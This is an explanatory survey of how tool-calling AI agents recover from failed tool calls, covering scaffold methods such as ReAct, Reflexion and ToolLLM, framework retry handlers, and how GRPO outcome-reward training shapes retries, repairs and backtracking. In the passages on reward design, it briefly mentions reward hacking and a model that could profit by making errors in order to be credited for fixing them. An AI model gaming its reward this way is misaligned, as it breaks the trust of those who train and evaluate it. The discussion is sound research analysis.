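# Learned error recovery and backtracking in tool-calling agents

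## What is error recovery in a tool-calling agent, and how did scaffolds supply it?

A tool-calling agent is a language model connected to a program that carries out actions for it. This program is usually called the scaffold, though many papers call it the "harness". The model writes a request, for example to search a database, run a shell command or change a calendar entry. The scaffold runs the request and adds the result to the model's input. After a tool call fails, the agent may still be able to complete the task correctly or, if that is impossible, tell the user why. Doing so is called error recovery.

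Tool calls often fail. Services time out, access tokens expire, developers rename parameters, and caches return old values. Between 2022 and 2024, researchers mostly handled these failures outside the model. They wrote prompts that demonstrated how to recover, or programs that restarted the model, stored notes for it, or made it try another approach. Many newer models have been trained with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and an algorithm adjusts its weights to favor the attempts that scored well. Experiments can test whether this training has taught models to recover by themselves and whether the surrounding programs are still necessary.

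### The agent loop

An agent works in a loop. The model emits a tool call, the scaffold runs it and appends the result to the conversation, and the model takes its next turn with the whole conversation as input. The loop ends when the model replies without calling a tool or when the agent reaches its turn budget, which is the maximum number of model turns or tool calls the scaffold allows. A trajectory is the complete record of one attempt, including the model's text, its tool calls and their results.

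Suppose a user asks an agent to move a meeting with a colleague, Ana, to her first free hour on Thursday. The agent has tools that read a calendar, change an event and send a message. On its first turn, the model reads Ana's Thursday calendar and finds that her first free hour is at eleven. On its second, it calls the tool that changes events, with the event's number and the new time, and the tool returns HTTP 503, the standard web code for a temporarily unavailable service. On its third, the model sends the same call again and receives a confirmation. On its fourth, it tells the user that the meeting is now at eleven.

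The loop handled a failed tool call like any other result. A trajectory is in an error state just after a wrong action or a failed call. In *Same Error, Different Recovery*, Woo, Conde and Reviriego (2026) stress that a failure reaches the model only as text in the conversation history. They call the first request to the model that contains the failed result the "decision step", because the model's next action depends on it. The model can repeat the call, repair its arguments, switch to another tool, go back to an earlier decision, or stop and report to the user.

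### Which response suits which failure

Repeating the call worked in the example because the fault was temporary. Other errors would have required a different response.

| What the tool returns | What is wrong | Suitable response |
|---|---|---|
| HTTP 503, a dropped connection or a rate limit | The service is down or busy for a moment | Repeat the same call, usually after a wait |
| "event_id must not be empty" | The model left out an argument | Repair the argument and call again |
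| "Unknown tool" | The provider has withdrawn the tool | Switch to another tool that can do the job |
| HTTP 403, token required | The agent lacks permission | Stop and tell the user |
| Ana's entries for the wrong week, with no error | The data are false | Return to the decision that relied on them and choose again |

Woo and colleagues sort explicit errors into transient, fixable, unrecoverable and ambiguous ones. A transient error clears if the agent repeats the call. Repeating the same call can't clear a fixable or unrecoverable error, but the agent has the means to change something when the error is fixable. An ambiguous error, such as a missing file or a shell command that returns a non-zero exit code, has no single right response. The agent may need to try another path, run another command or consult the user.

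Retrying is not always safe, even after a transient error. A timeout means that no answer arrived in time, but the server may still have carried out the request, so an agent that retries a payment may pay twice. For this reason, Woo and colleagues recommend retrying in deployed systems only where it does no harm, although they count it as the right action in their controlled tasks.

The failure in the last row of the table produces no error message. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (Kraishan, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of failure, which it produced by making tools fail on purpose, a method called fault injection. A loud failure returns an explicit error. Kraishan used a timeout, a tool that disappears, and a renamed parameter. A silent failure ("quiet" in Kraishan's wording) returns a well-formed result with wrong contents, such as a number that is off by 20 to 60 percent or a list with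 one element missing. The agent can detect it only from the content, and often only later. In the calendar example, the first sign might be Ana's reply that she is busy at eleven. Resending the change request would not help, so the agent has to backtrack, which means returning to an earlier decision and choosing differently.

Handling a failure therefore involves several abilities, and an agent can have some without the others. Kraishan records separately whether an agent treated a result as a problem, whether its next action differed from the one that failed, and whether the task ended in the state the same model reaches without the fault. An agent that doesn't notice the problem needs a different remedy from one that notices it but can't find a way around it. Changing the action isn't always better either, since the right response to the 503 in the example was to repeat the same call.

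### Code, prompt or weights

When an agent repeats a call after a 503 error, the retry can come from three sources. The scaffold may contain code that repeats failed calls. The prompt may tell the model to try again, or show it an example of an agent doing so. Or the model may retry without either, because it learned to during training.

An experimenter can tell whether a retry comes from the scaffold's code, the prompt, or the model's weights by changing one and holding the others fixed. If it comes from the code, the retry continues when the experimenter swaps in a different model and stops when they delete the handler, and the log shows the tool running twice for one call from the model. If it comes from the prompt, the retry becomes rarer when they remove the instruction or example. Any retrying that remains in a bare loop, with a plain list of tools and no advice about errors, comes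 from the weights. To credit a particular round of training, the experimenter also has to compare the models from before and after it on the same failures in the same scaffold.

Published tests do not always use such a bare loop. Kraishan used a system prompt that included an instruction to keep working toward the goal if a tool behaved unexpectedly. Every model received this instruction, so comparisons between models remain valid, but the prompt may explain some of the persistence in those trials. The prompt and weights also interact. Woo and colleagues found that the same error text can lead to different next actions depending on where it appears in the conversation.

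### ReAct and recovery by example

Kraishan notes that interleaving reasoning with tool calls became standard practice after *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022). At step *t*, an agent has a context *c*ₜ, which consists of all its observations and actions so far, and picks its next action from a set *A*. *ReAct* enlarges this set to *A* ∪ *L*, where *L* is the space of language. An action from *L*, called a "thought", has no effect on the outside world and returns no observation, but it is added to the context, so that *c*ₜ₊₁ = (*c*ₜ, thought), and later actions can depend on it.

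In ReAct, the model can use its written thoughts to respond to an error. After a fruitless search, it can write that it might try a related term, and then search for that term. ReAct used PaLM-540B, a large Google model, without changing its weights. The model followed the format of a few handwritten trajectories in the prompt, and some of the thoughts in those trajectories show this kind of reformulation. The model therefore detects the error by reading the result and chooses the next action, but it follows a pattern supplied by the prompt.

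On ALFWorld, a text game in which an agent does household chores through typed commands, the best of six ReAct prompts solved 71% of 134 games and the worst solved 48%. The best prompt without thoughts solved 45%. On WebShop, a simulated shopping site, the success rate was 40.0% with thoughts and 30.1% without. These results, from a 2022 model, measure success on whole tasks, so they don't distinguish better recovery after an error from better planning before one.

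Yao and colleagues also reported a typical failure of ReAct, in which the model repeated the same thoughts and actions and did not get out of the loop. They suspected that greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable next piece of text, might be part of the cause. Of 50 failed ReAct trajectories on HotpotQA, a set of questions that need facts from more than one Wikipedia page, they classed 47% as reasoning errors, a category that includes these loops. Another 23% followed a search that had returned nothing useful.

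ReAct's fallback for unfinished attempts was a rule outside the model. If ReAct gave no answer after seven steps, the agent stopped using the tool and took a majority vote over 21 answers that the model reasoned out from memory. This raised accuracy on HotpotQA from 27.4% to 35.1%, but the vote alone reached 33.4%, so most of the gain came from a method that makes no tool calls.

*On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) later disputed the explanation of ReAct's success. It attributed the performance to close similarity between the examples in the prompt and the task, and found that neither the interleaving of thoughts and actions nor the content of the thoughts accounted for it. Even trivial changes to the examples, such as synonyms, disturbed the results. If that is right, the apparent general ability to adjust to feedback came largely from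 the prompt, and would probably be weaker on errors that the examples did not resemble.

### Written lessons and self-criticism

ReAct had no way to learn from a failed attempt. *Reflexion* (Shinn et al., 2023) added one without changing the model's weights. A language model called the actor attempts the task, often in ReAct's format, and an evaluator scores the finished attempt. If the score is bad, a self-reflection model reads the trajectory and the score, then writes a short note on what went wrong and what to do instead. The program stores the note, resets the environment and restarts the actor with the note in its prompt. It usually keeps one to three notes, because models of the time had limited context windows.

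On ALFWorld, a hand-written rule could flag an attempt as stuck if the agent took the same action and got the same response for more than three cycles, or used more than 30 actions. The rule checked for the kind of loop that Yao and colleagues had described. Code also made the main decision about what to do next, which was to start over, while the model wrote the lesson and acted on it.

With this rule, the agent completed 130 of the 134 ALFWorld tasks over 12 consecutive trials, and Shinn and colleagues report an improvement of 22 percentage points over strong baselines. The comparison is a fair test of the notes because the ReAct agent, which lacked them, also got a reset and a new trial whenever the check fired. The ReAct agent stopped improving between the sixth and seventh trials. In its failed runs, it often acted as if it held an object it had never picked up, then continued for many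 steps without finding the mistake. On HumanEval, a set of short Python programming problems, Reflexion reached 91%, against 80% for GPT-4 without it.

Much of this help is hard to get outside a benchmark. On HotpotQA, the environment checked each answer against the correct one between trials and reported whether it was right, but a deployed agent will seldom have that signal. Resets are also easier in a simulation, whereas an agent that has sent a customer the wrong message cannot undo sending it.

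*Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023) removed the outside signal and had a single model write an answer, criticise it in response to a second prompt and revise it in response to a third, for at most four rounds. Earlier drafts and criticisms stayed in the prompt so that the model could avoid repeating its mistakes. The model detected the fault and chose the correction, and a program ran the cycle. The seven tasks involved writing, code and mathematics rather than tool calls, and the average gain over a single answer was about 20 percentage points.

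Self-Refine produced almost no gain in mathematics, with 0 points for GPT-3.5 and 0.2 points for both ChatGPT and GPT-4. The models could not tell that their solutions were wrong, and ChatGPT's criticism amounted to "everything looks good" in 94% of cases. When an outside source indicated whether the current answer was incorrect, the improvement rose to more than 5 points. Madaan and colleagues' models could therefore repair some errors once they were identified but rarely found them unaided. An agent facing a silent failure is in the same position. Kraishan makes the related point that Reflexion and Self-Refine both assume the problem has already been identified.

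### ToolLLM's search over tool calls

Reflexion recovers by discarding a whole attempt. Often only the last few steps are bad, and returning to the point where the agent went wrong would take less work. Qin, Liang and colleagues built a scaffold that does this in *ToolLLM* (2023). They had collected 16,464 working web interfaces (APIs) from RapidAPI, an online marketplace, and wanted ChatGPT to produce example solutions that used them. The ReAct format did badly in pilot studies. One early mistake could trap the model in a loop of malformed calls or calls to nonexistent tools, and the model explored few alternatives because it followed a single line of action.

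Their remedy treats an attempt as a tree in which every node is a decision about the next call:

1. The model makes calls one after another, as in ReAct, and each call adds a node beneath the last.
2. Besides the real tools the model has two extra functions, "Finish with Final Answer" and "Finish by Giving Up".
3. If the model gives up, the program abandons that node and opens a new one elsewhere in the tree.
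4. The prompt for the new node contains what the model tried before and asks for something different.
5. The search ends as soon as one path leads to an answer. Qin and colleagues went deep along one branch at a time for this reason, since exploring all branches level by level would have cost far more calls.

The model judges when a branch is hopeless, and the program then returns it to an earlier decision with instructions to choose differently. The model therefore never has to work out how to backtrack.

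Qin and colleagues compared the search with a single ReAct attempt and with ReAct run repeatedly until it had used as much computation as the search. The repeated runs counted as a pass if any one of them succeeded. ChatGPT passed 35.3% of the instructions with a single ReAct attempt, 44.5% with repeated attempts and 63.8% with the search. About 9 points of the gain came from having more attempts, and about 19 from organizing them as a tree. The search beat repeated attempts by 8.6 points on instructions that needed a single tool and by 28.2 points on the hardest group, which combined tools from different parts of a collection. ChatGPT also judged which attempts passed, and it agreed with human annotators 87.1% of the time.

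The benefit varied a good deal between models. In the main experiments, GPT-4 performed best without search and had the smallest gain of the models that could do the tasks at all, rising from 57.2% to 71.1%. Claude-2 was far weaker on these tasks but gained only slightly more (6.8% to 22.6%), so GPT-4's result is weak evidence that a better model leaves less for the program to do.

The largest gain went to ToolLLaMA, a small open model that Qin and colleagues had fine-tuned on 126,486 solution paths from the search. Its pass rate rose from 29.0% with ReAct to 66.7% with the search, so training on paths found by backtracking had evidently not taught it to do without the search program. A likely reason is that Qin and colleagues kept only the paths that passed and cut the abandoned branches. *Advancing Tool-Augmented Large Language Models* (2024) criticises this for wasting what the failed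 branches could teach, and proposes training on pairs of good and bad decisions from the same tree instead.

The search also has a practical limit that the pass rates don't reflect. It rewinds only the conversation with the model, so if a call in an abandoned branch placed an order, the order still stands.

### Retry handlers in current frameworks

The results above date from 2022 and 2023 and concern models that are now several generations old, but some of the techniques are still in use. *Increasing Resilience of Smart Home Agents* (2026) describes an agent with a Reflexion loop around a ReAct actor and a memory of at most three notes. An evaluator scores this agent after every action, whereas Shinn and colleagues' agent reflected between whole attempts. Much as in 2023, the stated advantage is that developers avoid the computation that reinforcement learning requires.

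Most current agent frameworks offer only a handler that runs when a tool raises an error. Some common protocols, including Anthropic's model API and the Model Context Protocol (MCP, a shared standard for connecting tools), support this with a flag that marks a result as failed.

Google's *Reflect and Retry plugin for ADK* (Agent Development Kit) intercepts a failed tool call, gives the model structured guidance for reflection and correction, and allows three retries per tool by default. The plugin detects failures and counts retries, but the model works out the correction. If the last retry fails, the plugin raises an error unless the developer has configured it otherwise. Developers can also extend the plugin to detect errors reported in normal responses, such as a status field that reads "error", but a plausible wrong number would still go undetected.

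LangChain, a widely used framework, divides the work between two pieces of middleware, meaning code that sits between the model and the tools:

- The tool-retry middleware repeats the call in code. By default it makes two further attempts, with a delay that starts at one second, doubles from one retry to the next and varies at random by up to 25%. Only when these attempts have failed does the model receive a message with the error and a chance to respond.
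- The tool-error middleware makes no retries. It turns an exception into a message that the model can read, so that the model can correct its arguments, where an unhandled exception would have halted the run. Errors in the form of the arguments take another route: according to LangChain's *ToolErrorMiddleware* reference page, a separate component catches them before the tool runs and turns them into messages too.

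When the retry middleware's second attempt succeeds, the conversation contains only one call and one good result, so anyone studying recovery would find no failure in that trajectory. By default, the middleware also repeats a call after any exception that it has no class for, so a permission error that a tool raises as an ordinary exception would probably get the same three attempts as a dropped connection.

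According to Woo and colleagues, the OpenAI Agents SDK has a configurable function that turns a tool's exception into a message to the model. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, lets a developer attach a hook, a small program that adds context to the conversation after a failed call. In both, code detects the failure and the model chooses how to respond. AWS's *AGENTOPS04-BP03 Develop fallback behavior and error handling for tool invocations* recommends retrying with growing delays after transient errors, and switching to alternative tools or a manual process when a tool stays unavailable.

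These handlers leave more of the decision to the model than Reflexion and ToolLLM do. Apart from automatic retries and call limits, they mainly pass the error to the model in readable form. None of the gains from 2022 and 2023 carries over to them, and their makers report none in the documentation. Woo and colleagues surveyed the handlers of all four frameworks in October 2026 and found no controlled evaluation of any of them.

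Some evidence suggests that models often need help to recover from an error. Woo and colleagues tested models on transient errors, where the right response was to repeat the call. The error stayed in the tool's message, as it would in a plain loop. Five of the six open models tested, which had 7 to 35 billion parameters, repeated the call in at most 37% of cases, and one of those five never did. All six are small compared with the leading commercial models. The study also compared ways of presenting an error rather than ways of training, so its figures don't show what reinforcement learning had contributed.

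### The claim about outcome training

Apart from ToolLLaMA, every method described so far leaves the model's weights unchanged. Reinforcement learning changes them, and what the model learns depends on what is rewarded. An outcome reward depends only on whether the finished task is correct. In the calendar example, the agent would receive 1 if the meeting ended up in a free hour and 0 otherwise, however many calls failed along the way. A process reward scores individual steps within the trajectory. It could give credit for repeating the call after the 503, or subtract credit for repeating a call that returned a 403. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) is one algorithm that can use an outcome reward to update the weights. It scores each sampled trajectory against the average of its group.

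An outcome reward scores only the final result of a task, not individual steps such as retries or loops. The claim in question is that models trained on this signal still learn when to repeat, repair, switch, backtrack and stop, and can therefore do without retry handlers, written lessons and search programs.

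## How can a reward for the final outcome teach recovery?

Outcome training can make recovery more common because some successful trajectories contain a failed call followed by a repair, and the algorithm reinforces everything the model wrote in them. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced GRPO, a common algorithm for training tool-calling agents this way.

### Advantages in a group of eight

For each task, GRPO samples a group of trajectories from the current model and gives each one a reward *r*ᵢ. Shang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *rStar2-Agent*, used it with an outcome reward of 0 or 1 to train a mathematics agent that writes and runs Python code. GRPO converts each reward into an advantage:

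*A*ᵢ = (*r*ᵢ − mean(*r*)) / std(*r*)

If a trajectory's advantage is positive, the update raises the probability of every token (a word or piece of a word) that the model wrote in it. A negative advantage lowers those probabilities. Text returned by the tools is part of the context, but the model does not learn to produce it.

Suppose the calendar agent attempts its task eight times. Four attempts succeed without an error. In a fifth, the model leaves out the event's number, reads the message "event_id must not be empty", adds the number and succeeds. The other three fail. The mean reward is 5/8 = 0.625 and the standard deviation is √(0.625 × 0.375) ≈ 0.484, so the advantages are:

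| Trajectories | Reward | Advantage of each |
|---|---|---|
| 4 without an error | 1 | +0.77 |
| 1 with a failed call and a repair | 1 | +0.77 |
| 3 that fail | 0 | −1.29 |

The repaired trajectory gets the same advantage as the clean ones, and that advantage applies to every step in it. The update therefore makes both the repair and the faulty call more likely.

These two effects occur in different contexts. The model wrote the repair after reading the error message, so the update teaches it to supply the number when that message appears. It wrote the faulty call before any error, at the point where the four clean trajectories contain a correct call. Those four correct calls also get +0.77 each, and making them more likely leaves less probability for the faulty one. If one of the failed attempts had also begun with the faulty call, its −1.29 would have outweighed the +0.77 the faulty call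 received from the repaired trajectory.

A good call can likewise get a negative advantage. *TAPO* (2026) gives the example of two trajectories with identical tool calls but different final answers. GRPO reinforces the calls in one and penalises them in the other during the same training step. *TACO* (2026) points out that the advantage is constant across a trajectory, so it cannot separate one call's contribution from everything else that affected the result.

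### Avoiding errors and repairing them

Over many groups, some of these accidents cancel out. A toy model, invented for illustration and not taken from any of the papers, shows what pressure remains. An agent makes an error at its first step with probability *p*. Without an error it always succeeds. After an error it recovers at its second step with probability *r*, and otherwise it fails. Its chance of success is

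*J* = (1 − *p*) + *p*·*r*

A small increase in *r* raises *J* by *p* times that amount, so the incentive to learn recovery is *p*. A small decrease in *p* raises *J* by 1 − *r* times that amount, so the incentive to avoid errors is 1 − *r*.

An agent that errs in 40% of attempts and recovers from a quarter of its errors has a success rate of 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.70, and its incentive to avoid errors is 0.75. If training raises its recovery rate *r* to 0.9, the success rate rises to 0.96 and the incentive to avoid errors drops to 0.10, even though the agent still errs in 40% of attempts. Conversely, an agent that errs in only 5% of attempts has an incentive of 0.05 to improve its recovery, because few of its trajectories contain an error to recover from.

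In this model, making an error never raises the outcome reward, since a repaired trajectory earns 1, the same as a clean one. The model also leaves out the turns that real repairs use up and the error messages they add to the context. These may cause later mistakes and so restore some of the incentive to get the call right the first time.

### Mistakes inside rewarded trajectories

Shang and colleagues observed this tolerance of errors when they measured the share of tool calls that failed in trajectories ending with the correct answer. Under plain GRPO, the share fell at first and then levelled off at about 15% for Qwen2.5-32B and 10% for Qwen3-14B, two open models from Alibaba. The same models made fewer errors when Shang and colleagues changed which trajectories they trained on, which suggests that the plateau was not the limit of the models' coding ability.

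The "resample on correct" method leaves the reward at 0 or 1. It samples 32 trajectories for each problem and keeps 16. It keeps half of the failures, chosen at random to preserve the variety of mistakes, and half of the successes, with a preference for those with few failed calls and clean formatting. A success without any tool calls counts as if half its calls had failed, so that the selection doesn't favor avoiding the tool. In a 300-step comparison with plain GRPO, the method produced shorter responses and higher accuracy on two years of AIME, an American mathematics competition.

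Shang and colleagues decided against subtracting points for failed calls. They argue that such penalties can discourage exploration early in training and invite reward hacking, in which a model raises its score without doing the task better. But their selection method also has a drawback, because it is most likely to drop successes that contain errors, including the recoveries. In the group of eight, the repaired trajectory would be the first candidate for removal.

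*CLEANER* (Xu, Chen and Li, 2026) rewrites the trajectories instead. When its Python code fails, the model sees the error and gets up to three attempts to correct it. If a correction runs, CLEANER replaces the failed code with it and deletes the error, so that the model appears to have been right the first time. It keeps the original reasoning if the two versions of the code are similar enough, and otherwise replaces the reasoning too. The method depends on the model's ability to repair its code, but removes most of the repairs from the training data.

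Training Qwen3-4B this way raised its score from 66.7% to 72.7% on the 2024 AIME and from 59.4% to 67.1% on the 2025 AIME. The higher scores were measured with the rollback program still running. With it switched off, the trained model scored 72.1% and 64.6%, so most of the gain was in the weights. The gain also depended on the training settings. At half the learning rate, the two methods were only 0.9 points apart on the 2025 problems.

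When training an older model, Qwen2.5-7B, Xu and colleagues left 30% of the trajectories uncleaned so that the model would keep its ability to debug. They evidently expected a model to lose this ability if its training data contained no errors. The 4B model was trained without such a mixture, but the benchmark scores don't show whether it became worse at recovering, because they measure success on whole problems.

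Xu and colleagues also tried to use the errors they had deleted, by pairing each failed call with its correction and training the model to prefer the correction. The model got slightly better at repairing particular pieces of code, but its overall success rate didn't improve and training later collapsed. Their explanation is that many failed calls result from faulty reasoning earlier in the turn, which penalizing only the call doesn't correct.

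Another option is to assign credit to individual decisions. In *Of Errors and Echoes*, Diao, Yang and colleagues (2026) have a language model judge which decisions introduced an error, missed a chance to correct one, or repaired one. An agent that looks up the stock of the wrong item gets no extra penalty if nothing has yet revealed the mix-up, but it does if it continues after the mismatch is visible. When repairs are rewarded directly, a model could gain by making a mistake and then fixing it, a risk that pure outcome rewards avoid. Diao and colleagues therefore cap the credit for repairing a self-made error at a fraction of the penalty for making it.

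### Getting a recovery into the sample

An outcome reward can strengthen a recovery only if the model happens to produce one during training. In the toy model with *p* = 0.4 and *r* = 0.25, one trajectory in ten contains a successful recovery, and 57% of groups of eight contain at least one. If *r* is 0.01, only 3% of groups do. The incentive to recover is 0.4 in both cases, but with the lower *r* the algorithm rarely has a successful recovery to reinforce.

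The repaired trajectory pairs the message about the missing event number with a specific call that worked. Penalizing the three failed attempts would not provide that information. One might have repeated the call unchanged, another invented a number, and the third given up. Making all three less likely leaves countless other continuations, most of them useless. A common objection to outcome training is that a penalty for failure identifies a wrong action without identifying the right one, and this still applies when the model never samples a successful recovery. *Robust Tool Use via Fission-GRPO* (2026) addresses that case by constructing recoveries for the model to learn from.

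Penalties alone can still teach some useful behavior. When an agent can realistically only repeat a call or give up, making one less likely makes the other more likely. Shang and colleagues found that penalties also helped against repetition. They counted trajectories that exceeded the length limit as failures, and the model soon returned to shorter responses after spikes in overlong output. When they discarded those trajectories instead, the model exceeded the limit more often.

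Training strongly reinforces a rare recovery. If only one of eight trajectories succeeds, its advantage is √7 ≈ 2.65, while each failure's is −0.38. But the estimate of what success looks like then rests on a single sample, a drawback that *Learning Robust Reasoning through Guided Adversarial Self-Play* (2026) derives formally. The update is noisy because it reinforces anything incidental in that trajectory as strongly as the repair.

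The model also has to call tools often enough to encounter errors. *Agent Explorative Policy Optimization for Multimodal Agentic Reasoning* (2026) reports that only about 20–35% of sampled trajectories under GRPO used a tool. The model could learn nothing about how to write a tool call from the rest. The paper's method keeps the reasoning that leads up to a tool call and resamples the continuation several times, so the group is more likely to contain a correct trajectory that includes a tool call.

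### Leaving enough turns for the repair

A repaired trajectory takes more turns than one without errors. If the turn budget ends before the repair, the attempt counts as a failure and GRPO penalises the steps that were leading to a solution.

*Thinking vs. Doing* (2025) trained agents to imitate their own successful trajectories on WebArena, a set of simulated websites, and compared limits of 5, 10 and 20 steps. The shortest limit left only quick successes to imitate, and the resulting agent often stopped early even when the test allowed far more steps. Longer limits helped on sites that needed exploration and made little difference on simpler ones. The longer limits also slowed learning, because it was harder to tell which steps had mattered.

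Later work therefore changes the budget during training. *Long-MDR* (2026) starts training research agents with a small budget and raises it to 75 turns, on the grounds that extra turns early in training mostly make failures longer. Zhang, Meng and colleagues (2026) found in *Elastic Horizon* that the benefit of a larger budget levels off on two tool-use benchmarks, AppWorld and the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard (BFCL). Their controller adjusts the budget by tracking the 90th-percentile length of successful trajectories.

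### Groups in which every attempt fails

GRPO learns from differences in reward within a group, so a group needs both successes and failures. If all eight attempts fail, every reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero. The model then learns nothing from a trajectory that repaired three errors and failed at the last step, or from one that repeated a failing call until its turns ran out. Groups in which every attempt succeeds have no effect either, so once a model always recovers from a certain error, plain GRPO no longer trains it to avoid that error.

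If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *s*, all *K* attempts in a group fail with probability (1 − *s*)ᴷ. *I-SDPO* (2026) calculates that 18.5% of groups of 16 contain no success when the success rate is 10%, and 2.8% when it is 20%. The hardest tasks, on which recovery might help most, are the most likely to produce no signal.

Such groups appear to be common. *Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO* (2026) logged 800 groups of four attempts at mathematics problems, and in 69% of them all four attempts received the same reward. In *Max Out GRPO Signal* (2026), a model trained with plain GRPO solved only about 35% of the hard problems at least once in 16 attempts. *Train Less, Learn More* (2026) found a strong negative correlation (−0.86) between the share of problems with no success and a model's performance. The correlation doesn't show which causes the other, since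 a weaker model also fails more often.

There are several ways to get a signal from these problems. *Max Out GRPO Signal* starts the model partway through a known solution, at a point from which the model sometimes succeeds. *Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO* scores attempts against a fixed reference instead of the group's mean, so that a group of failures still pushes the model away from what it tried. With four attempts per problem, this raised accuracy on grade-school mathematics from 28.4% to 73.8%. With eight, accuracy was 85.8% using the fixed reference and 81.7% using the group's mean, so a larger group alone gave most of the benefit. Neither experiment involved tool errors, and a known solution to a tool task may contain no error to recover from.

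### Recoveries inside failed trajectories

An agent can also repair an error and then fail later in the same trajectory. For example, it may fix the missing event number and then move the wrong meeting. In a mixed group, GRPO gives the repair the same advantage of −1.29 as the mistake that caused the failure.

Failing agents tend to make more calls, which adds to the problem. Suppose that in the group of eight, each clean success took one call, the repaired one took two and each failure took four. The successes contain six calls at +0.77 each, or +4.6 in total, and the failures contain twelve at −1.29 each, or −15.5. If every call has the same weight, training discourages tool calls overall, even though most attempts succeeded.

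*When Credit Turns Against Tools* (2026) proves a version of this for a variant of GRPO that averages rewards over turns. Within a mixed group, net credit on tool calls is negative exactly when failed trajectories contain more tool-call tokens per turn than successful ones. *DeepSeekMath*'s formula averages over each trajectory first, so long and short trajectories count equally. Many newer implementations average over all tokens together, which gives long failures more influence. In the experiments, this weighting turned the net credit on tool calls from positive to negative in 73.6% of batches.

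The accompanying training run fits the analysis. Qwen2.5-3B improved at first on mathematics problems with a code tool, then fell below a comparison model without one. It kept calling the tool about as often, but a smaller share of its calls ran successfully. Models were more likely to make another call after a failed one, and they retried more often in trajectories with wrong answers. Training therefore often penalized a successful retry for an unrelated failure.

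To fix this, *When Credit Turns Against Tools* raises the advantages of all tool-call tokens in a group by the same amount to bring their average up to zero whenever it is negative. Calls from successful trajectories still get more credit than calls from failed ones. Together with two other changes, this improved average accuracy on six reasoning benchmarks by 4.61 points for a 1.5-billion-parameter model and by 3.61 points for a 3-billion-parameter model.

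### Training collapse

Training sometimes destroys a model's ability to call tools. Hao, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Why Multi-Step Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Collapses and How Supervisory Signals Fix It*, trained two small Qwen models on 300 multi-turn tasks from BFCL. The reward was 1 only if both the final state and the calls needed to answer the user matched the reference. GRPO alone lowered Qwen2.5-1.5B's average score from 3.5% to 0 and Qwen3-1.7B's from 12.5% to 1.5%.

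This happened because training inflated the probability of the special markers that open a tool call or end a turn, as the models' outputs showed. Fragments of tool-call markup first appeared in ordinary replies. Eventually, the model opened a tool call and ended its turn without writing anything in between. An agent that no longer makes usable calls can't recover from an error.

Hao and colleagues argue that the collapsed Qwen2.5 model kept its underlying skill. They tested it on ACEBench, another tool-use benchmark. In the call format used for training, it scored 0, compared with 31.6% for the starting model. In ACEBench's own format, it scored 24.75%, close to the starting model's 26%.

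Their most successful remedies alternated reinforcement learning with supervised training on worked examples. When every attempt at a task failed, they trained the model on the correct solution, which supplied the positive example that the attempts lacked. This brought the averages to 20% and 23.25%. Adding written analyses of the failed attempts gave 25.75% and 19.5%. Much of the improvement probably came from the examples, since supervised training alone reached 16.75% and 20%. The alternating methods also made the Qwen2.5 model dependent on the training format, and its score in ACEBench's format fell to 12% or less.

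Other papers explain collapse differently. *Turn-PPO* (2025) attributes it partly to noisy advantage estimates over many dissimilar turns. *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search* (2025) attributes it to lazy likelihood displacement. *Fission-GRPO* summarises this as penalties on failed trajectories also suppressing the valid steps they contain. *CIGPO* (2026) shows why a collapsed model may not recover with more training. In its HotpotQA run, every attempt eventually broke the required format and received the same penalty of −2, so all advantages were zero and learning stopped.

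The accounts also disagree about whether outcome rewards are enough. Hao and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning alone is insufficient for stable training on long tool-use tasks. Their models had fewer than 2 billion parameters and started with little skill at the task, so the result may not extend to larger models. *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search* reports strong results from outcome rewards alone with a stabilised version of GRPO. Shang and colleagues' 14-billion-parameter agent, which had supervised training in tool use but not in reasoning, improved on outcome rewards for 510 steps. Its training also collapsed when they continued past that point, and raising the limit on tool turns from 10 to 20 did not prevent the collapse.

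## Do agents trained on outcomes recover better than before training?

A controlled comparison of small models suggests that agents recover better after outcome training. The trained models recovered from errors more often than their earlier versions did from the same errors, although their ordinary decisions were no better and sometimes slightly worse. Other papers and company announcements also credit reinforcement learning with teaching models to correct themselves, but most of their evidence is single examples or counts that don't measure recovery separately.

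### Reports of emergent self-correction

OpenAI's September 2024 post *Learning to reason with LLMs* states that reinforcement learning taught the o1 model to recognize and correct mistakes in its written reasoning and to try another approach when the current one was failing. OpenAI's *Introducing deep research* (2025) states that training on hard browsing and reasoning tasks taught a web-browsing agent to carry out multi-step plans, "backtracking and reacting to real-time information where necessary".

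OpenAI's *Deep research*, the safety report for the same agent, reports that the training signal came from another model, which graded each response against a known answer or, on open-ended tasks, a rubric. This is close to an outcome reward, although a rubric can also give partial credit.

OpenAI's statements about correction and backtracking deserve some weight because the company can inspect its own training runs. But they include no rates and no comparison with the same model before training, and a company announcing a product has reasons to describe it favorably.

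Feng, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *ReTool*, trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct to solve mathematics problems using Python. A correct final answer earned a reward of 1 and any other answer −1, with no credit for code that ran. In a problem about coins, the model's program called a function named "greedy" without defining it. After the model received the error message, it wrote "Oops, the functions need to be defined in the same scope" and produced a corrected program that ran.

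Feng and colleagues call this behavior emergent because their training data contained no explicit examples of correcting code. Before reinforcement learning, however, they fine-tuned Qwen on existing written solutions in which a language model had replaced the hand calculations with code. They told the language model to write executable code, so the examples probably contained few failed programs and repairs. They also told it to keep any unsuccessful attempts in the original reasoning, so the examples probably did show Qwen how to abandon a failing line of thought and start another.

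For the conference version of the paper, Feng, Huang and colleagues (2026) added a count of words such as "oops" and "wait" that appeared between a failed program and the next one, at checkpoints saved during reinforcement learning. The frequency of these words peaked early in training, then fell and levelled off. They attribute the fall to the model getting better at writing correct code and so having less to correct.

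That explanation is plausible, but the count depends on both how often the code failed and how the model responded to failures. It also doesn't show whether the second program worked. A model can write "oops" and then repeat its mistake, or fix it without comment.

The paper does compare accuracy before and after reinforcement learning. The model solved 40.9% of the 2024 AIME problems with the warm-up alone and 67.0% after reinforcement learning. Better mathematics, better first programs and better recovery could each have contributed to that gain.

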